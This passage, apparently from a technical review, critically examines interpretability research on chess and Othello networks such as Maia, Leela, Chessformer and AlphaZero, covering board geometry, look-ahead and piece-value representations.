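Linear probes detected the 172 concepts with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a low setting changes how Maia-2 uses its information about the position, not whether it has that information. Retraining only the final output layer raised accuracy at the lowest setting to 82.8%, which supports this conclusion more strongly than steering does.

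The gains from steering are partly due to the choice of positions. In every position, Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating setting and found the best move at higher ones. The best move also dealt with the concept in question, such as a threatened piece, while the blunder did not. Strengthening the features for a threat therefore pushed the network towards the best move. The results are good evidence that the features affect relevant moves, but steering might not improve play in ordinary positions.

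The random features are also a weak control. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are off in any one position, and multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero, so many of the random edits may have changed very little. Strengthening active features for a different concept would be a fairer comparison. Jiao and colleagues made a similar comparison for the retrained output layers and found that, on average, a layer trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions chosen for other concepts, at every rating setting except the lowest.

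## Whether models represent the layout and regions of the board

Even if probes can accurately decode the contents of all 64 squares, the network may not represent how the squares are arranged. It might encode neighbouring squares in similar ways, treat a region such as the centre as a unit, or rely on particular squares when it chooses a move. These are separate possibilities, and the evidence for each comes from different models.

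### Whether neighbouring squares have similar representations

Researchers usually train a separate linear probe for each square, so nothing in the method connects the directions for e4 with those for e5. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg designed a probe for Othello-GPT that describes all the squares in a common form. It has one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each label (own disc, opponent's disc or empty). It scores label *c* on square *s* as

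$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c, \qquad B = M(x)$$

Here *x* is the activation, and *M* is a learned linear map that turns its 512 numbers into a table *B*. Only *B* changes from one position to another. In the version Lee and colleagues analysed most closely, each square's vector has 52 numbers and each label's vector has two, so *B* has 52 rows and two columns.

The probe uses 52 numbers per square, so the 64 squares have to share rows of the table, and how they share them can reveal structure. With 64 numbers per square, each square could have its own row, and the probe would be equivalent to a set of ordinary linear probes. The 52-number probe still classified 99% of squares correctly at layer 7, using 56,582 weights compared with 98,304 for a full set of linear probes.

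Lee and colleagues then checked whether similar vectors belonged to neighbouring squares. For each square, they took as many of the most similar vectors as the square has neighbours, which is three for a corner, five for other edge squares and eight for the rest. About 60% of these vectors belonged to neighbours, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Most of the others belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

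They also tested how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors. They ran the same test on two baseline probes. They trained one on real Othello positions, but with a random vector for each disc and square in place of Othello-GPT's activations, and the other on boards with random contents.

| What the probe learned from | Variation in similarity explained by distance |
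|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 54% |
| Real positions, random vectors | 24% |
| Boards with random contents | 3% |

The 3% is effectively zero. The 2,016 pairs of squares fall into 63 groups by row and column distance, so the group averages would explain about 3% of the variation even in numbers unrelated to distance.

The 24% is more informative because it comes from the game itself. In Othello, a new disc must be next to an opponent's disc, and a move often flips several discs in a row, so neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. A compressed probe can pick up this pattern independently of the network. The gap between 24% and 54% is the evidence that Othello-GPT's own activations reflect the layout of the board.

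Edits made with Lee and colleagues' probe changed the predicted moves almost perfectly, but so did edits made with ordinary linear probes. The result therefore doesn't help decide whether the network uses separate vectors for squares and colours, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does. They chose the strength of each edit separately for each test position, so both results are a best case.

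In another comparison, they compressed the ordinary probes to the same number of weights with a standard method, and accuracy fell to 85%. They don't appear to have retrained the compressed probes, whereas they trained the tensor product probe at its smaller size, so some of the 14-point gap may come from that difference.

No one appears to have published a version of this test for a chess model. Its random-vector baseline would be even more important in chess, because neighbouring squares often have similar contents for much of the game, such as the row of pawns in front of each king. The notation matters too, because a character-level model could encode e4 and e5 similarly due to their shared letter. Toshniwal and colleagues' model would be a better subject because it uses one token per square. For instruction-tuned models, researchers have to rely on behavioural tests, such as rotating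 or mirroring the board in the prompt.

### Distance on a chessboard

A chess test would also need a different measure of closeness. A rook on an empty board can go from a1 to a8 in one move but needs two to reach b2, and a knight on e4 needs three moves to reach e5. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, point out that many transformers use position encodings that weaken attention between distant tokens. This suits ordinary text, but in chess the square at the far end of a bishop's diagonal may be more relevant to the bishop than the square beside it. A chess network could therefore represent the layout well without giving neighbouring squares similar vectors.

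Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a network around this idea. Chessformer is the design of Maia-3 and of recent versions of Leela. It has one token for each of the 64 squares. When square *i* draws on square *j*, the score before softmax is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + G_{ij}$$

The first term compares two vectors computed from the activations on the two squares, as in standard attention. The second, which Monroe and colleagues call Geometric Attention Bias, is a number for that pair of squares. The network compresses the whole position into a short vector and uses it to mix a set of learned 64-by-64 templates into a table *G* of these numbers for each attention head, so the table can change during a game.

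In one example, the network computes attention from a white rook on c1. The geometric term is high for squares a rook's move away, and the usual term is high for important pieces. Together they direct attention to a pinned black knight on c5.

Monroe and colleagues compared the two terms more generally by running Maia-3 on 30,000 Lichess positions. In each head, every square has a row of 64 scores, one for each square it can take information from. The researchers calculated how strongly these rows correlated.

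| Part of the attention score | Same square, different positions | Different squares, same position |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric term | 0.770 | 0.005 |
| Usual term | 0.230 | 0.816 |

The geometric term depends mainly on the square, and the usual term depends mainly on the position. But the correlations alone don't show that the geometric term follows the layout of the board, because a fixed table of random numbers would also give each square a stable row unrelated to the other squares' rows.

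The 0.005 is not evidence against a representation of the layout either. A knight on e4 can reach only dark squares and a knight on e5 only light ones, so a head that followed knight moves perfectly would give these neighbouring squares rows with no high scores in common. An average over all pairs can also hide similarities between particular squares.

The maps of individual heads provide better evidence. In Leela's last layer, the geometric term of one head covers many kinds of movement early in the game but mostly king moves late in the game, when the king becomes active. Monroe and colleagues describe their results on the network's internals as preliminary.

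Their tests of playing strength provide some indirect evidence. They trained small networks of about four million parameters that differed in the information they had about the squares:

| Information about squares | Matches the engine's preferred move | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each square | 56.6% | 0 |
| A learned bias for each row and column difference | 57.5% | +40 |
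| Geometric Attention Bias | 58.5% | +83 |

The network with only a learned vector for each square starts with almost no information about the layout. If someone scrambled the squares in the same way in every position, it could learn nearly as well. It still matched the preferred move almost as often as the other networks, so it must have learned from the games which moves connect which squares. Monroe and colleagues did not examine how it represents those connections.

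### Why a count of pieces in the centre proves little

Training a probe to predict the number of pieces in a region, such as the centre, is not enough to show that a model represents that region. The probe would almost certainly succeed with any model from which individual squares can be read linearly, even if the model had no representation of the centre.

Suppose that a linear readout for square *s* gives a value close to 1 if the square is occupied and 0 if it is empty:

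$$o_s = w_s \cdot x + b_s$$

The number of pieces in the centre is then

$$o_{d4} + o_{e4} + o_{d5} + o_{e5} = (w_{d4} + w_{e4} + w_{d5} + w_{e5}) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

This is also a linear readout whose direction is the sum of the four squares' directions. In the Scandinavian position after 3. Nc3, the black queen is on d5 and the other three squares are empty, so the total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. If the queen retreats to a5, the total becomes 0.

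The same calculation works for a3, f2, c6 and h7, which no player treats as a region. After 3. Nc3, there are pawns on f2 and h7 and nothing on the other two squares, so the total is 2. A model with 64 accurate linear readouts would let a probe count the pieces in any of the 635,376 possible groups of four squares.

Several other properties of a region have the same weakness. A probe can determine whether White has more pieces than Black in the centre by subtracting one sum from another. It can also detect whether the centre contains any pieces by checking whether the count is above 0.5. A weighted sum can even capture some measures of control, such as the number of knights and pawns that attack the centre, because a knight on c3 attacks d5 and e4 whatever else is on the board.

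A weighted sum of separate squares cannot exactly express attacks along lines. For example, a bishop on g2 attacks d5 only if f3 and e4 are both empty. The squares around a king are another useful case because they change as the king moves, so a model has to combine the king's location with the contents of other squares to count the pieces there. A probe could still do quite well by always counting the pieces around the usual castled position, so the test should include plenty of kings in unusual places.

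A convincing test for a region would therefore need stricter baselines than an untrained network:

- The probe on the network should beat a linear probe that receives only a list of the pieces on each square, like the bitboard baseline in the study of pins.
- It should do better on the centre than on arbitrary groups of four squares that are occupied about as often.
- After a researcher removes the directions for the four separate squares from the activation, the count should remain easier to recover for the centre than for those other groups.

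The comparison in the last test is necessary because a probe can infer some of the missing information from the rest of the board. If a queen is still in play but isn't on any of the other 60 squares, it must be in the centre.

Intervening along the probe's direction would have the same problem as the count. That direction is the sum of four square directions, so adding it to the activation would edit all four squares, and that alone could change the model's moves. Lin and colleagues describe another learned feature in Leela, besides the one for squares of the king's colour, that is active on the eight squares around a king.

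### Centre control in the searchless transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues for strategic themes, including two about the centre. This network receives the position as a FEN string, followed by a possible move.

The ordinary chess positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme. Lomasov and colleagues used six themes: control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, knight outposts, open files and diagonals, and pawn advances on each side of the board. They also collected 240 positions, 40 per theme, from strong players' games of Chess960. This variant shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the centre as the same four squares.

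They took activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 and trained three kinds of probe. The first looks for a "concept vector" *v* that gives positions with the theme a higher score than positions without it:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{ReLU}(v \cdot r_i^- - v \cdot r_i^+)$$

In this formula, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the activations for the positions with and without the theme in each pair, and *B* is the number of pairs. The loss increases whenever the position without the theme has the higher score. The λ term favours vectors that use few of the activation's 1,024 numbers. The second probe is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The first two probes use only the activation at the last token, which stands for the move. The third is a small neural network that receives the activations at all 79 tokens.

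The table shows accuracy for the two themes about the centre. "Ordinary to Chess960" means that Lomasov and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary positions and tested it on Chess960.

| Theme and probe | Ordinary only | Ordinary to Chess960 | Both combined | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre control, concept vector | 77.2% | 72.9% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| Centre control, logistic | 70.6% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 65.9% |
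| Centre control, neural | 57.2% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 56.5% |
| Central pawn play, concept vector | 85.7% | 74.6% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Central pawn play, logistic | 81.8% | 72.6% | 82.7% | 70.4% |
| Central pawn play, neural | 66.8% | 56.7% | 69.8% | 62.6% |

The concept vector may score higher partly because of how Lomasov and colleagues measured accuracy. They don't say how they scored it, but its training suggests that they counted how many pairs of positions it put in the right order, which is easier than classifying positions one at a time. If the scores for the two groups of positions followed bell curves of equal width, a probe that classified 70% of positions correctly would order 77% of pairs correctly. That seven-point difference is about as large as the gap between the concept vector and logistic regression for centre control.

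### The fall on Chess960 and in deeper layers

Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy falls by 10–20% on Chess960 and conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. Accuracy fell much less for centre control, by 4.3, 1.5 and 5.3 percentage points for the three probes, which was the smallest fall among the six themes for each probe. Only four of the 18 falls across all themes and probes were larger than ten points, two for knight outposts and two for central pawn play.

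The Chess960 sample is also small. An accuracy of 73% measured on the 40 examples of centre control alone would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a fall of four points could easily be due to chance.

A larger fall in accuracy could come from the probe instead of the network. If central pawn play in the Strategic Test Suite often involves the same few pawn structures, the probe may learn to recognise those structures. It will then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represents the theme equally well in both kinds of game. Training the probe on one collection of ordinary positions and testing it on another would show how much a change of collection lowers accuracy.

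The lower scores from training on Chess960 alone also have a simple explanation, which is that the probes had very little training data. With five-fold cross-validation, each linear probe has 1,024 inputs but learns from only about 192 positions, of which 32 have the theme.

The other main finding is that the probes were less accurate in deeper layers. Their accuracy was mostly between 70% and 85% in layers 2 and 5, but between 50% and 65% by layer 15. When the concept vector for central pawn play was trained on ordinary positions and tested on Chess960, its accuracy fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50%. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a move from human-like representations to "alien" ones that are better for winning games.

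A less dramatic explanation may be that the activation was read at the last token, where the network has to evaluate the proposed move. By the final layers, that activation may contain mostly an evaluation, and information about the centre could remain at other tokens or have already been used. The neural probe does receive the other tokens, but it first gives each one a single weight and adds their activations together. It therefore can't read one number from the token for d4 and a different one from the token for e5, which may be why it scored lowest throughout.

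We would also expect high accuracy in the early layers if the probes read the themes from the arrangement of the pieces. Lomasov and colleagues give no results for an untrained network or for a probe on a plain list of pieces. The 77% accuracy for centre control therefore shows that a simple probe can extract some information related to the theme from the early layers, but not that the network represents the centre as a unit.

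### The squares that Leela relies on for a move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked which squares affect a network's choice of move. They used a 15-layer version of Leela, without its usual search, that has a separate activation for each square, so a researcher can change the activation on one square without changing the other 63. A move-sequence model doesn't separate the squares this way, because a single activation at the latest token may hold the whole board.

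In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues first ran Leela on this position, then on a copy with a small change on h6 that made the knight move much less attractive. They copied the activation for one square at one layer from the second run into the first and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. (For a probability *p*, the log odds are the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*).)

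In the early layers, the largest effect came from h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although White would not move there until after Black's reply. In the last layers, the effect shifted to g6, the destination of the move that Leela had to choose.

This pattern held on average over about 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the destination of the player's follow-up move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the changed one and the destinations of the player's two moves, which is a stricter test than using a typical square. That largest effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

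A probe also identified the destination of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The probe received the destination of the first move, and the test included only puzzles that Leela solved, so the 92% figure does not measure the probe's accuracy in ordinary positions.

Jenner and colleagues also kept only puzzles that a weaker version of Leela failed to solve, and they chose changes to the board that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that had just moved there. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed.

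### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, grouped the puzzles by which moves ended on the same square. The example above has the pattern 112, because the first two moves end on g6 and the third ends on h4. If all three moves end on different squares, the pattern is 123.

The destination of a later move by the player mattered most when the opponent's preceding reply landed on the square the player had just moved to. It mattered less when all three squares were different, and least when the player's later move landed on the same square as the reply. Cruz found this ordering for the player's second and third moves (moves 3 and 5 when both players' moves are counted) and suggests that it also applies to the fourth (move 7). Probes identified the square for move 7 poorly, though better than on an untrained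 network.

The starting squares of the moves had almost no direct effect. Leela seems to store information about a future move on the square where the piece will land. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same tendency and were unsure why, since Leela's output stage uses both the starting and landing squares.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Disrupting the destination of one first move made Leela more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often had the same effect. This suggests the network holds information about both lines at once.

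Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network could have learned that h4 is important in positions like this one without representing the moves that lead there. In either case, its choice depends heavily on a few separate squares, and the tactics of the position determine which ones.

This doesn't rule out a role for regions. Patching one square at a time can miss information that the network stores in several places. If every square around the king held the same information about the king's safety, replacing it on one square might change little. A better test would be to patch all those squares together and compare the effect with that of patching an equally large group elsewhere.

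### Attention heads that follow one piece's moves

Leela's attention heads provide clearer evidence that it represents the geometry of chess. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These 78 heads, out of the network's 360, are spread fairly evenly through the layers. They found at most a few heads for queen moves and suspect that Leela combines the rook and bishop heads instead.

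Leela's input already contains some of this information. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the input for each square includes a list of the squares that at least one type of piece could reach from it in one move on an empty board. For e4, the list marks 35 squares, 27 a queen's move away and eight a knight's move away. The list doesn't identify which piece can make each move, so Leela had to learn the separate movements of knights, bishops and rooks in training.

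To test whether the heads affect Leela's choices, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that the heads carried away from the destination of the player's follow-up move. If a rook made that move, they blocked only the rook heads. They left the connection between the rook's starting square and its destination intact, so that the network could still represent the move but not what the rook would attack afterwards.

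In 60% of the puzzles tested, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5, equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 18%. Blocking heads for other types of piece or attention from a random square had little effect, which suggests that the result is specific to both the square and the type of piece.

One other head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the destination square of the follow-up move to the destination square of the first move. Setting the entry for these two squares in its attention pattern to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 entries together. Cruz found that this head was important mainly in puzzles with the pattern 112, particularly those that ended in checkmate. Cruz also found that another head in the same layer was more active in puzzles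 without checkmate.

Attention heads tied to how a piece moves also appear in Maia-3. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 heads in a 23-million-parameter version, one at a time. The main test used moves that fork a king and queen, and Litman repeated it with the network's rating input set to each level from 700 to 2500.

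The attention pattern of one head in the sixth layer follows knight moves. As the rating increased, this head and one in the last layer became four to eight times as important for knight forks. At a rating of 2500, they accounted for 30% of the total effect of all the heads. An earlier head seems to attend to valuable pieces diagonally close to a square. It affected forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks, and its effect stayed roughly constant.

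| Forking piece | Change in the average depth of the effect, from 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|
| Knight | +0.88 layers |
| Bishop | +0.55 layers |
| Rook | +0.52 layers |
| Pawn | +0.52 layers |

The network's weights were the same at every rating, so these changes came only from the rating input. A higher rating made Maia-3 rely more on its existing heads specialised for knights. Litman also found smaller shifts towards deeper layers for quiet moves and blunders, so part of the change was not specific to forks.

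The descriptions of what these heads attend to are less reliable than the measurements of their effects. Litman drew the attention maps for only one position, and had already corrected the description of the supposed fork detector in Maia-3.

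## Whether models represent the relative value of pieces

Leela's attention heads for knight, bishop and rook moves show that a network can distinguish piece types by how they move, but it could do this without ranking them by value. Chess players also use "value" for three different quantities, and a network might represent any one of them without the others.

The Scandinavian position shows how a queen's fixed value, the material balance and the queen's worth in a particular position differ. After 3. Nc3, suppose Black ignores the attack on the queen and plays 3... a6. The queen's fixed value, which is the same in every position, is still 9. The material balance is still zero, because White hasn't taken the queen yet. But the queen is worth almost nothing in this position, since White can capture it for free next move.

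Even the fixed values are not entirely settled. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual scale of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 to the Modenese School of the eighteenth century. Several later authors rated the bishop slightly above the knight, and grandmaster Larry Kaufman's system changes the values once the queens have left the board. A model that represents fixed values therefore need not match the usual scale exactly, but we would expect it to rank pawns lowest, then knights and bishops close together, then rooks, then queens.

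### Why a probe for the material balance proves little

From White's point of view, the material balance is

$$M = \sum_p v_p\,(n_p^{\text{White}} - n_p^{\text{Black}})$$

where *p* runs over the five types other than the king, *v* is the value of a type and *n* is the number of such pieces that a side has left. If White takes the queen with 4. Nxd5, the two sides have equal numbers of everything except queens, so *M* = 9 × (1 − 0) = 9.

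Each *n* is a count over the 64 squares, so *M* is a weighted sum over squares. A linear probe can therefore compute *M*, like the number of pieces in the centre, from any network in which linear probes can accurately read what is on each square.

The values *v* come from the researcher's labels. If the labels counted a queen as 1 and a pawn as 9, a probe could learn that scale too, and its correct output after 4. Nxd5 would be 1. So an accurate probe for the material balance is no evidence that the network represents the values. A better test has to derive the piece values from the network's own behaviour.

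### The weights in AlphaZero's evaluations

The closest positive evidence comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess engine. Its network takes the board as input, but is convolutional rather than a transformer. Each layer updates a square using information from only that square and its neighbours. AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each move and a value *v* between −1 and 1 that predicts the game's result.

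McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested how well the piece counts alone could predict *v*. They fitted the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

Here *d* is the number of pieces of one type that the side to move has, minus the number its opponent has. The weights *w* are those that brought the formula closest to AlphaZero's output on 100,000 positions from human games, in all of which the two sides had different numbers of at least one type of piece. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a value in pawns.

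The tanh function keeps the forecast between −1 and 1, so it compresses large advantages more than small ones. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a queen a weight of 1.9. The forecast is then 0.20 for a side that is one pawn ahead and 0.96 for a side that is a queen ahead. If we compared these forecasts directly, a queen would seem to be worth fewer than five pawns, although its weight is 9.5 times that of a pawn.

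McGrath and colleagues found that the weights settled near the conventional values after about 128,000 of the million training steps. They show the weights as curves, but *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), an earlier DeepMind study, lists numbers from a very similar fit. That fit predicted the results of games that AlphaZero played against itself, rather than the network's forecasts. The study repeated the fit for several chess variants, using 10,000 games for each.

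| Piece | Ordinary chess | No castling | Torpedo (pawns can always advance two squares) | Pawns can also move sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3.05 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 3.13 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| Rook | 5.63 | 5.02 | 3.58 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 9.5 | 9.49 | 7.12 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the usual scale. When pawns can move sideways, the values of the other four pieces fall to between 53% and 62% of their ordinary level. Most of this drop must come from the pawn becoming more useful, because the other pieces' values are measured in pawns.

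These fits show that the conventional scale is more than a human habit, because a system that had never seen a human game arrived at something close to it. They are weaker evidence about what the network represents. A side with an extra queen usually wins, so any accurate forecast of results must weight queens far more than pawns on average. A network could do this by assessing threats, open lines and king safety, and a fit to the piece counts would still recover weights near 9 and 1. The weights describe only how the output depends on material across many positions, so the network may not hold a separate number for each piece type.

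### When material starts to matter

McGrath and colleagues also tracked the fit during training, using six of Stockfish's measures instead of the piece counts. Material and space were the first to have a detectable effect on AlphaZero's forecasts, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights didn't rise substantially until about 32,000 steps.

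Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reached a similar view from the games before seeing these results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude sense of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps had a solid one. The later version won all 100 games between them. These observations help link AlphaZero's forecasts to its moves, although it was also improving in other ways between the two versions.

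The same fit would work on any transformer that forecasts results, such as Leela or the searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) reviews an earlier, related analysis of an AlphaZero-style transformer. That analysis explained the network's predicted chances of winning using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. It combined the contributions by input channel, such as the map of one type of piece, across whole datasets. This method is coarser than fitting a value for each type.

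A move-sequence model outputs only moves, so a researcher would need a substitute for the forecast. The researcher could, for example, give the model a position with two possible captures and record which one it outputs.

### How compactly AlphaZero encodes material

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues give evidence from inside the network in a longer version of the study, the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They trained linear probes on every layer and penalized the total size of each probe's weights, which forces the probe to rely on a small part of the activation.

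For a measure of material based only on piece counts, the probes could predict either side's total from every layer, and even from the raw input. They could predict the difference between the two sides only after AlphaZero had trained, and they were more accurate at deeper layers. This seems odd at first, because the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

The likely explanation is that the penalty makes the probes imprecise, and the difference between the sides requires more precision than either total does. McGrath and colleagues scored probes by

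$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true values}}$$

As an invented example, suppose each side's material varies by about 10 points from position to position, and a probe is typically wrong by 2 points. Its *r*² is 1 − 4/100, or 0.96. If the errors for the two sides are independent, the variance of the error in their difference is 8. But the sides are nearly level in most positions, so the difference may vary by only 2 points, a variance of 4. A probe that always output the average difference would then be more accurate.

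McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers encode the material difference compactly, so a probe no longer has to add up the pieces square by square. Their result is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe's accuracy, because the penalty discourages the probe from summing over all the squares.

The conclusion has two weaknesses. First, the penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If the activations in a later layer are ten times larger, a probe can produce the same output with weights a tenth of the size, so its penalty is smaller unless the researcher rescales the activations first. Second, the later layers also help compute the forecast of the result, which usually favours the side with more material, so a probe might be reading the forecast rather than the material. Testing positions where the two favour different sides would help to separate them, such as one where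 a player is a rook down but about to give checkmate.

The pattern was different for Stockfish's own material score, which includes adjustments for the position. In well-trained networks, the probes predicted this score most accurately from an early layer, and their accuracy fell sharply in later layers. AlphaZero may use this information in later computations and then discard it, or it may change it into a form that linear probes can't detect.

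These probes concern the balance as a whole and do not recover a separate value for each type of piece. Neither do the "value" features in Leela, which respond to the predicted result.

### What a piece is worth in one position

A simple way to measure a piece's worth in context is to remove it and see how much the evaluation changes. Tang and colleagues define the worth of piece *x* in position *P* as

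$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

where *E* is an engine's evaluation and *P* ∖ *x* is the same position without the piece. A positive score favours White, so Black's pieces normally have negative values. In the Scandinavian example after 3... a6, removing Black's queen would hardly change the evaluation, because a strong engine already expects White to take it.

Tang and colleagues used Stockfish 17 to compute this for about 12.3 million pieces in 533,540 positions from grandmaster games played in 2023. They trained two kinds of network to predict the results without running the engine. One kind received only the type, colour and square of the piece. The other also received a 512-number summary of the whole board, produced by an autoencoder trained to compress and rebuild positions.

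| Positions | Average error without the board | Average error with the board |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games from 2023 | 78 centipawns | 65 centipawns |
| Games by Magnus Carlsen | 83 centipawns | 73 centipawns |

In two positions with a black bishop on g7, the network that received the board predicted a value of −453 centipawns for the bishop when White's pawns blocked its diagonal and −950 when it was active. The networks that did not receive the board predicted −539 in both positions, because the piece and square were the same.

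Measuring a piece's value by removing it doesn't work for kings, and it sometimes leaves an illegal position. For example, if a black bishop pins a white knight to the white king and it is Black's turn, removing the knight would leave White in check with Black to move. Illegal positions and technical problems with Stockfish ruled out about 1% of the pieces.

Tang and colleagues' results don't show whether chess-playing models learn what pieces are worth in context. The labels came from Stockfish, the autoencoder learned only to rebuild boards, and the predictors learned the values directly from the labels. But their data would make a good test for a network such as Leela, which has a separate activation for each square. A researcher could train a probe to predict a piece's worth from the activation on its square. The probe would be evidence that the network represents worth in context only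 if its error were below 78 centipawns, the error when predicting from the piece's type, colour and square alone.

Results from AlphaZero hint that such a probe might work. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe on the tenth layer to predict the score from Stockfish 8's evaluation function. Among the positions with the largest errors, 12 had a probe score that was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function still counts a queen that is about to be captured, because the engine relies on its search to find the capture. The probe's errors suggest that AlphaZero's activations already reflect the loss. These are only a dozen extreme cases, all involving a queen, so they don't show that the network also represents smaller changes in a piece's value.

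### Sharing the evaluation among the pieces

Removing one piece at a time can give misleading results when pieces work together or do the same job. If two rooks both guard against checkmate on the back rank, removing either one may change little, although losing both would lose the game. Spinnato deals with this by calculating Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. It averages the effect of adding a piece over every possible combination of the other pieces:

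$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of pieces other than the kings, and *S* is a set of those pieces that doesn't include piece *i*. The function *f* gives White's chance of winning, converted from Stockfish's score, when only the kings and the pieces in *S* are on the board. If the pieces are added one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the pieces in *S*, and no others, come before piece *i*.

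In Spinnato's first example, White has rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a queen on c6, and Stockfish considers the position level. The queen's value comes from four comparisons:

| White's rooks on the board | White's chances without the queen | With the queen | Change in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 1.7% | −48.3 | 1/3 |
| e4 only | 98.3% | 27.7% | −70.6 | 1/6 |
| e3 only | 98.0% | 28.3% | −69.7 | 1/6 |
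| Both | 99.7% | 50.0% | −49.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum for the queen is −56 points. The same calculation gives +28 for each rook, so the three values add up to zero, as they should in a level position. Removing one piece at a time from the full board gives −49.7 for the queen and about +22 for each rook. These figures add up to about −6, which would wrongly suggest that Black is better.

Here the queen is worth exactly two rooks, but that ratio depends partly on measuring value in percentage points. Without the queen, the first rook raises White's chance of winning by about 48 points and the second by less than 2, because White is already almost certain to win with one rook. The AlphaZero fit uses a tanh function to deal with the same problem.

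In another of Spinnato's examples, a free white rook has a value of 0.56 and a black rook hemmed in by pawns has a value of 0.32, although both would count as 5 in the material balance. The number of combinations grows with the number of pieces, exceeding a billion for 30 pieces, so Spinnato samples up to 10,000 of them to limit the computation. Spinnato assigns a value of 50% to positions that remain illegal even after changing whose turn it is.

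Like the labels in *PAWN*, these values come from Stockfish's evaluations and do not involve a language model's activations. The method would be easy to apply to a network that takes the board as input and predicts the result, because a researcher can delete a piece from the input. A model that reads move sequences is harder to test this way because no ordinary game record leads to the same position with one piece missing. The researcher would have to edit the model's internal representation of the board, and such edits can make its representation of other pieces less clear.

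### Comparing piece types by their similarity

Representational similarity analysis can also test whether a network arranges the piece types by value. A researcher would first get one vector for each of the five types, for example by averaging the probe directions for knights over all 64 squares, and then measure the distance between each pair of vectors, which gives ten numbers. A second list would contain the differences in value for the same pairs, such as 0 for a knight and a bishop and 8 for a pawn and a queen. If the network arranges the types by value, the two lists should correlate strongly.

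In *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) applied the method to whole positions. One part of their network turned pictures of chessboards into a description of the position, and the other was an implementation of AlphaZero that had learned from labelled examples instead of self-play. They ran 5,000 pictures through the network and measured, at each layer, how much the activations differed between each pair of pictures.

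They then tested how well these distances matched differences in the pixels, in the number of pieces on the board and in Stockfish's score. The early layers mainly reflected how the pictures looked, and later layers increasingly reflected the chess. Including all three measures in one regression was sensible because two positions with similar scores may also look alike or have similar numbers of pieces.

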